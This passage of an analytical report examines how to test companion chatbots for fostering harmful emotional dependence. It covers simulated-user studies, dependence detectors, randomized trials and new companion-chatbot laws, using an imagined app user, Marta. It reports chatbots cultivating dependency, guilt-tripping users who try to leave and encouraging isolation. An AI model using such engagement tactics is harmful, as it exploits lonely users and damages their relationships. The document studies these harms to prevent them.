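Shen and colleagues also try to trace harm backward. When a day scores 1 or less, the judge looks for the "seed event", the earliest reply that led to it, and takes a point off the earlier days involved. A reply that seemed acceptable on day 2 can lose a point because of what happened on day 5, since later events can change what an earlier reply means. But the procedure starts only after an openly risky reply, and Marta's history may not contain one.

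### Scenarios built from reported cases

Researchers can also start from harm that has already happened. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 reported cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. For each case, the researchers recorded what the AI did and what followed. They then varied the user's age, gender and income and the details of the story to produce 2,160 scenarios.

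An LLM wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. In one addiction scenario, a young child starts by talking about her puppy, later calls the chatbot her "secret best friend", and is eventually late for ballet because she would rather practice with the chatbot. Four models replied to these scripts, producing 157,054 exchanges, or about 18 per conversation.

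Another LLM judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Excluding the opening messages, it judged that 37% of replies made further harm more likely, 53% made it less likely and 10% made no difference. GPT-5 did best and Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play, did worst. The models date from 2025, so current ones may score differently.

In most conditions, the models responded worse to early warning signs, when a small change might help most, than to later ones. Excluding neutral replies, 48% of replies in the first stage of a condition made things worse, compared with 35% in the fourth. Only the fifth stage, which exists just for homicide, had a higher rate than the first.

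Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed the judge one exchange at a time, without the rest of the conversation, so that earlier replies would not influence its verdict on the current one. They also gave it a description of the scenario, including the expected outcome. The study therefore suggests that a reviewer can recognize a harmful contribution in a single exchange if they already know the expected outcome, but the Hollis reviewers don't have that information.

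A reviewer could instead reread the whole conversation after every message. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this approach in a small feasibility study. "Parasocial" describes a one-sided attachment to a character. Anthropic's Claude wrote 30 conversations of 20 messages each for the study. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a flattering chatbot without one, and ten showed neither. Claude also reviewed the conversations, voting five times after each message.

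When the researchers required all five votes to agree, the reviewer caught all ten parasocial conversations within the first three exchanges and raised no false alarms. With a simple majority, it also flagged six of the ten flattering conversations. When one vote was enough, it flagged nine of the flattering conversations and three of the neutral ones.

This is some evidence that relational harm doesn't always stay hidden until late. Some users reveal an unhealthy attachment immediately, and one invented user called the chatbot "the only source I trust now" in their first message. But a model wrote the conversations to display the problem, and a model from the same family judged them. Marta wouldn't send a message like that in her first weeks.

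### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users do not become attached to anyone. An LLM playing a user can write that it missed the character all day, but it has no friends to lose and won't lose sleep if the app shuts down. Any change in a simulated user comes from rules or instructions that the researchers chose.

| Test | Approximate length of the longest runs | How the simulated user changes |
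|---|---|---|
| *CompanionSafe* | 7 turns | Has a fixed background and instructions to apply pressure |
| Juneja and Lomidze | 40 exchanges, then up to 15 turns per scenario | Stays in character, with a second program checking every message |
| Chandra and colleagues | 15 turns | Has levels of distress and trust that respond to each reply |
| Shen and colleagues | 210 turns over 30 simulated days | Has traits that move by up to 0.2 a day |
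| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 18 turns on average | Gets worse according to a script, whatever the AI replies |

In three of these tests, the chatbot cannot harm the simulated user, because the researchers either keep the character constant or decide its decline in advance. In the two with users who can change, the result depends partly on the rule for change, just as the date of harm in the model depends on the 2% that fades. With a faster rate of recovery, the same chatbot might appear harmless.

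The test runs are also short. Marta sends about 7,000 messages in twelve weeks and passes 210 in her second week. Shen and colleagues simulate a month of events, but with far fewer messages than she sends in a month. The tests also focus on replies, although the notification scheduler accounts for much of why Marta returns to Hollis.

Most of the simulated users are in distress or trying to provoke harmful responses, whereas Marta is only tired. Some of the models that Shen and colleagues tested did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, possibly because open distress triggers safeguards. If so, someone who never sounds unwell might get the least protection.

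Simulations can test how the product behaves in a relationship. Researchers can find out, without a real attachment, whether a companion still mentions a user's friends after a month of canceled plans. Finding out whether those replies change anyone's life requires data from real users. Nguyen and colleagues started from such data partly because it is hard to tell from a single message whether someone's use has become compulsive or exclusive.

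### Turning failure patterns into threats

The failures found in these tests could give threat modelers the prompts they lack. Chandra and colleagues turned the failures they found into 23 patterns, each with a recommendation for designers, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sorted the harmful replies into 15 patterns. The Hollis team could rewrite the relevant patterns as entries in the extended misuse case.

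| Pattern | Source | Field | Possible entry for Hollis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis fatigue: the chatbot treats repeated distress as routine | Chandra and colleagues | What carries over | Canceled plans from all earlier sessions, not only tonight's |
| Dependency cultivation: replies encourage the user to come back | Chandra and colleagues | What each run changes | The character promises to wait for news of her day, so she reports to it before she calls her sister |
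| Normalizing avoidance: distraction comes before responsibilities | Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | What each run changes | The character treats a missed dinner as a well-earned rest |
| Reassurance during withdrawal | Juneja and Lomidze | What each run changes | She hears that the character is all the company she needs |
| Validation without reframing: sympathy and nothing else | Chandra and colleagues | When to act | After a set number of sympathetic replies about staying home, the character suggests another date |

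The team can then turn each entry into a test. For example, they could write a script in which a user cancels one plan a week for twelve weeks, and run it on Hollis with the memory and the scheduler switched on. The testers would check whether the app's behavior changed as the cancellations added up, rather than whether any one reply was acceptable. They could repeat the test whenever the company changed the model, the character's instructions or the notifications.

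The team should think through each recommendation before adopting it. Chandra and colleagues suggest delaying the chatbot's replies to discourage users from expecting it to be constantly available. The delay might make Hollis less absorbing, or it might keep Marta looking at her phone through dinner, waiting for a reply. The patterns also come mostly from conversations about mental illness, so a team that relied on them alone could overlook users who are mentally well but slowly becoming isolated.

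Some of the recommendations already have the form that the extended template needs. For example, Chandra and colleagues propose that a chatbot counter validation without reframing by offering another view or a way of coping after "N consecutive validations". That rule has a count and a threshold, but they don't say what N should be.

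## Whether harmful dependence can be specified in advance

To choose N, the Hollis team would have to decide what it is trying to prevent. "Attachment" is too broad, because many users want a character they can grow fond of. "Harmful dependence" is closer, but two testers reading the same chat might disagree about whether it had begun.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that harmful dependence is harder to define for comfort than for advice, because a sympathetic reply can't be wrong in the way that advice can, and a limit on quantity would require somebody to decide how much comfort is too much. They therefore describe emotional overreliance as 14 behaviors that a reader can recognize in a transcript. They list 35 harms separately so that researchers can check how often the behaviors and harms occur together.

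### Counting behaviors and harms

Nguyen and colleagues applied both lists to their 114 donated conversations, which came from 110 adults and excluded pure role-play. At least three annotators read each conversation. They found one or more of the 14 behaviors in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Twelve conversations (10.5%) showed relational harm, most often a negative emotion such as anger or sadness.

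The most common behavior, treating the AI as a real companion, occurred in 58 of the 72 conversations. Marta probably did this on her first evening, and the company would have wanted her to.

Suppose Hollis detected the 14 behaviors without error and raised an alarm about every conversation that contained any of them. On the donated conversations, the result would be as follows.

| | Harm visible | No harm visible | Total |
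|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | At most 12 | At least 60 | 72 |
| No alarm | Possibly none | At most 42 | 42 |
| Total | 12 | 102 | 114 |

At most one in six flagged conversations would show harm, compared with about one in ten conversations picked at random, so the alarm would not be much of an improvement. Some of the other 60 users may have been harmed without mentioning it in the chat, but the team couldn't use the alarm to identify them.

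The overlap between behaviors and harms may also come partly from the lists themselves, since "emotional dependence" is listed as a behavior and "dependency" is one of the most common entries on the list of harms. One participant told her chatbot that she would always love it and be grateful for its help in hard times. Nguyen and colleagues give this as an example of attachment, another listed harm, but she might well have called it a benefit.

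They recommend acting on behaviors that recur and combine, such as repeated deference together with distress, rather than on any single behavior. This would reduce alarms, since five conversations contained about 61% of the messages that showed a behavior. But donated chats can't show which patterns come before harm and which are harmless, so we don't know whether the remaining alarms would be more accurate.

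### Detecting the behaviors automatically

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three openly available language models could detect the behaviors. They gave the models one message at a time, with up to five turns of context on either side. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one setup met their standard for satisfactory detection.

The two failures were compulsive returning and statements that the user no longer needs other people. No setup detected any instance of either. These behaviors are the closest to Marta's case, but the conversations contained only one instance of the first and five of the second, so the result is weak evidence that software can't detect them. Human annotators agreed less about compulsive returning than about any other behavior for which Nguyen and colleagues could measure agreement.

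The successful detectors would also do worse in a real product. The test sets contained four other messages for each one that showed the behavior, and real chats contain far more. For example, users said that the AI understood or supported them as no human could in only 16 of 12,726 messages. Suppose a detector caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, which would easily meet the standard. About 82% of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only about 14 of its roughly 650 alarms would be correct in the full set of conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results don't show how precise the detectors would be in everyday use.

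### Trials that lasted several weeks

Conversations alone can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. It randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, and 155 completed the study.

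The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a broad measure of how people feel about their social lives), or their ratings of how the daily task affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks (averaging about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference was gone by day 21. Someone who wants company could turn to a friend or go back to the app.

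This is good evidence against large, rapid harm to the average user. But a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group could easily miss a difference smaller than roughly 0.45 standard deviations. It could also miss severe harm to two or three people.

Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. A company that asked users whether the app was good for their friendships might therefore get encouraging answers that meant little, and would do better to ask when they last saw a friend.

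*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 participants, which Brigham and colleagues cite. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

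People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less, and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), −0.05 for socializing (0 to 5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5). Participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average falls in both loneliness and socializing could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

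The differences between the assigned groups were small. At equal amounts of use, dependence was 0.07 lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 lower with the expressive voice than with text. It was also slightly lower among people assigned personal topics than among those who chose their own. These advantages faded among heavy users. A rule against warmth or personal topics might therefore do little to prevent dependence.

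A newer four-week trial does show that the way a product treats users can cause attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internals to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user to varying degrees. The relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, even though the quality of the relationship declined over the four weeks. Attachment was strongest when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, so a company that toned down a very clingy character could strengthen users' attachment to it.

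The Hollis team could test for that before release, since it controls the character's manner. But attachment is not the same as harm, and none of these trials resembles Marta's twelve weeks. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. All three trials would have ended before the week she first skipped dinner.

### Users who are both helped and hurt

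Companions also benefit some people. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users credited a companion with making them less lonely or less suicidal, and surveys in which 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

A single user can benefit from a chatbot and also show signs of dependence on it. One participant, who treated her chatbot as a romantic partner, told it she was alive partly because of its help. She also felt guilty for not spending more time with it and was hurt when it stopped sending her affectionate messages. People would disagree about whether to weaken this relationship or leave it alone if some looked only for dependence and others only for benefit.

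Safety measures can themselves cause harm in cases like hers. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) describe a chatbot that is sympathetic for an hour until a safety rule suddenly replaces its replies with a standard refusal and a hotline number. They argue that an attached user may experience this as rejection when she most needs support, and may be less willing to ask anyone for help afterwards. They compare the switch to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

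Their evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. It consists of one anonymous social media post, some users' complaints about refusals, and an analogy with therapy. The donated conversations add a little support. One participant's chatbot had sensibly encouraged her to see a therapist, but the suggestion reminded her of help she couldn't get. She replied that she could not afford a therapist and was beginning to hate herself.

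Ni and Yang would replace the sudden refusal with a gradual one. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. When a rule applies, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain the rule in plain words, make clear that the limit is not the user's fault, and offer at least two safe choices, such as calling a helpline or writing to someone they trust. Ni and Yang call this a design hypothesis, and nobody has shown that it works better. It could also delay urgent help if the chatbot explained for too long.

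The same concern applies to one constraint the Hollis team derived with STPA, which requires the scheduler to stop its reminders when a user's messages double. If the character wrote to Marta every day for a month and then fell silent, she might think she had offended it. The app could instead tell new users that it writes less often when they chat more, and reduce the reminders over a week or two.

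Nguyen and colleagues similarly propose responses that match the evidence. If a user keeps letting the AI judge her feelings, it could ask what she thinks before giving an opinion. If she begins to treat the AI as her only support, it could mention other people in her life. A company should need more evidence for stronger interventions, because a mistaken suspension could take away someone's main source of comfort, while a mistaken question about her own opinion wastes only a few seconds. An automated alarm alone should never trigger a drastic intervention.

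### Laws as specifications

Legislators have had to turn these distinctions into rules that companies can follow. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes recent chatbot bills as attempts to determine "the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship". Laws in California, Washington state and China take three different approaches.

#### California: disclosure and crisis protocols

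The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a chatbot must be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship to fit the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

The definition describes Hollis well, but the duties barely address Marta's problem. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might be misled. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. California has no ban on manipulative engagement as strong as Washington's or Oregon's, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). A team could test compliance in an afternoon, largely because the law requires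 so little concerning dependence. The legislature may change that. In July 2026, a bill to amend the section on companies' duties was before an Assembly committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

#### Washington: a list of tactics

Washington's governor signed a more detailed law in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent manipulative techniques that cause a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. The law gives eight examples:

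1. Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
2. Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
3. Imitating a romantic partnership
4. Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
5. Output designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
6. Encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
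7. Statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the user must return often
8. Requests for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship

A team could turn most of these into tests. For the fourth, it could have a scripted user say goodbye several hundred times and count the replies that sound hurt. For the first, it could read the messages the scheduler sends. A friendly question about how someone slept, sent because she has been quiet, is arguably a prompt to return for companionship, so this law covers something that every reviewer of Hollis's individual messages had approved.

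The fifth example describes Marta's isolation almost exactly, but the words "designed to" again make intent matter, and nobody designed Hollis's sympathetic replies to keep her from her friends. A company could also comply with the fourth example and still use the hint that kept people longest in the farewell experiment, since "one more thing to tell you" expresses neither distress nor guilt. The general ban on manipulative techniques might cover this hint, but a tester would need a lawyer's opinion first.

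None of this would help Marta, because she is an adult. The eight examples apply only when the company knows that the user is under 18 or aims the chatbot at minors. For adults, companies must disclose at the start and every three hours that the chatbot is artificial, and must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Ni and Yang's gradual refusal could also conflict with the first example. The refusal ends by telling the user that she and the chatbot can continue when she comes back, which is reassuring but also prompts her to return for emotional support.

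#### China: the outcome itself

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, and most of them apply to users of every age. They come closest to describing what happened to Marta. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. A separate clause prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers also may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

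The ban on inducing dependence seems to describe a causal chain in which excessive catering leads to dependence, which then damages relationships. To test it, a team would have to define "excessive", measure dependence, and find out whether the app had harmed the user's friendships. The rule about goals is easier to check because an auditor can read the company's targets. But the Hollis company's target is returning users, which sounds harmless.

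Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules need better definitions and use too crude a standard to identify vulnerable people. They suggest taking a user's mental state into account. This might protect some people better, but companies would have to collect even more sensitive information, and it might still miss someone like Marta, who was only tired.

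Other parts of the rules are more precise. When a user asks to leave, for example by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule would cover both the hint and the guilt, if "good night" counts as asking to leave. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Marta might never see this reminder, because she spreads her 150 messages over the whole day.

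If a provider discovers that a user tends toward excessive dependence, it must remind her prominently that an AI writes the replies, which Marta has always known. Because the duty begins only on discovery, it could reward a company for not looking, although the rules separately require providers to be able to warn users about dependence.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the ordinary maximum fine under the rules at about $15,000, or $30,000 when a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which a large company would probably fear more.

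#### Which rules a team could test

| Rule | Where | Could the Hollis team test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Remind known minors to take a break every three hours | California | Yes, with a clock and a test account |
| Don't simulate hurt or guilt when a minor wants to leave | Washington | Yes, with scripted goodbyes |
| Don't prompt a minor to return for companionship | Washington | Yes, by reading the notifications |
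| Don't produce output designed to isolate a minor | Washington | Only the obvious cases, because the rule depends on intent |
| Stop promptly when a user asks to leave | China | Yes, once the team has listed the phrases that count |
| Don't induce dependence that damages real relationships | China | No, because the team would need to know how users' lives change |
| Warn users who show signs of excessive dependence | China | The warning, but not whether the right users get it |

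A team can test the rules that describe what the product does, but not those that describe what happens to the user or what somebody intended.

### What the team could specify now

The Hollis team could therefore begin its specification with tactics and apply Washington's list to adults as well as minors. It would drop the words "designed to" and add the hint that there is one more thing to say. It would probably also have to drop the ban on romance, since adults may want it from a companion.

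A scripted test can't prove that a tactic never occurs, but the team can use it to estimate an upper limit on how often it does. If 200 goodbyes produce no manipulative reply, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At that rate, a user who said good night every evening for twelve weeks could still get about one such reply. If 2,000 goodbyes produced none, about one in eight of these users could still get one.

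The team could also specify how users cut back or leave. Marta should be able to stop notifications, cancel her subscription and delete her account without the character commenting. A tester can compare the number of steps each takes with the number needed to sign up. Chinese providers must normally tell users before closing a service, and Hollis could promise the same, given the grief that followed Soulmate's closure.

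The specification can include responses to repeated patterns even though the right threshold is unknown. The team might decide that after three canceled plans in a month the character suggests a new date, and that after six it asks whether Marta would like fewer notifications. Both numbers are guesses, but the responses are mild enough that a false alarm does little damage, and testers can check that the character gives them. The rule requires only a count of the canceled plans Marta mentions, not a diagnosis of dependence.

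### What needs monitoring after release

Until people use Hollis, the team can't know whether it reduces the time they spend with friends. The team could then test this with the kind of experiment the company may already run on its notifications. Half of a group of consenting new users would get the normal notification schedule, and the other half would get at most two notifications a week. Once a month, the company would ask everyone in the group how often they had seen friends or family.

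Because the team would compare groups, it wouldn't have to read anyone's chats or decide which individuals were dependent. It would need roughly 1,350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points in socializing scores. That figure comes from the approximation 16 × 0.92² ÷ 0.1², where 0.92 is the standard deviation of those scores in the ChatGPT trial. The experiment should run for at least twelve weeks, since the only change visible in Marta's first four weeks would have been a new subscription.

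An average could still hide serious harm to a few people, so the team should also count how many people in each group had almost stopped seeing others. Before the experiment starts, the team should write down what result would make it change the schedule and who has the authority to change it. Otherwise, the growth team could decide afterwards that the difference was too small to matter.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could use signs of dependence to increase engagement. At Hollis, the people who adjust notifications should see only group results. A list of users who have nobody else to talk to would help the company protect them, but it would also show the growth manager from "Sell by guilt" whom to contact first.
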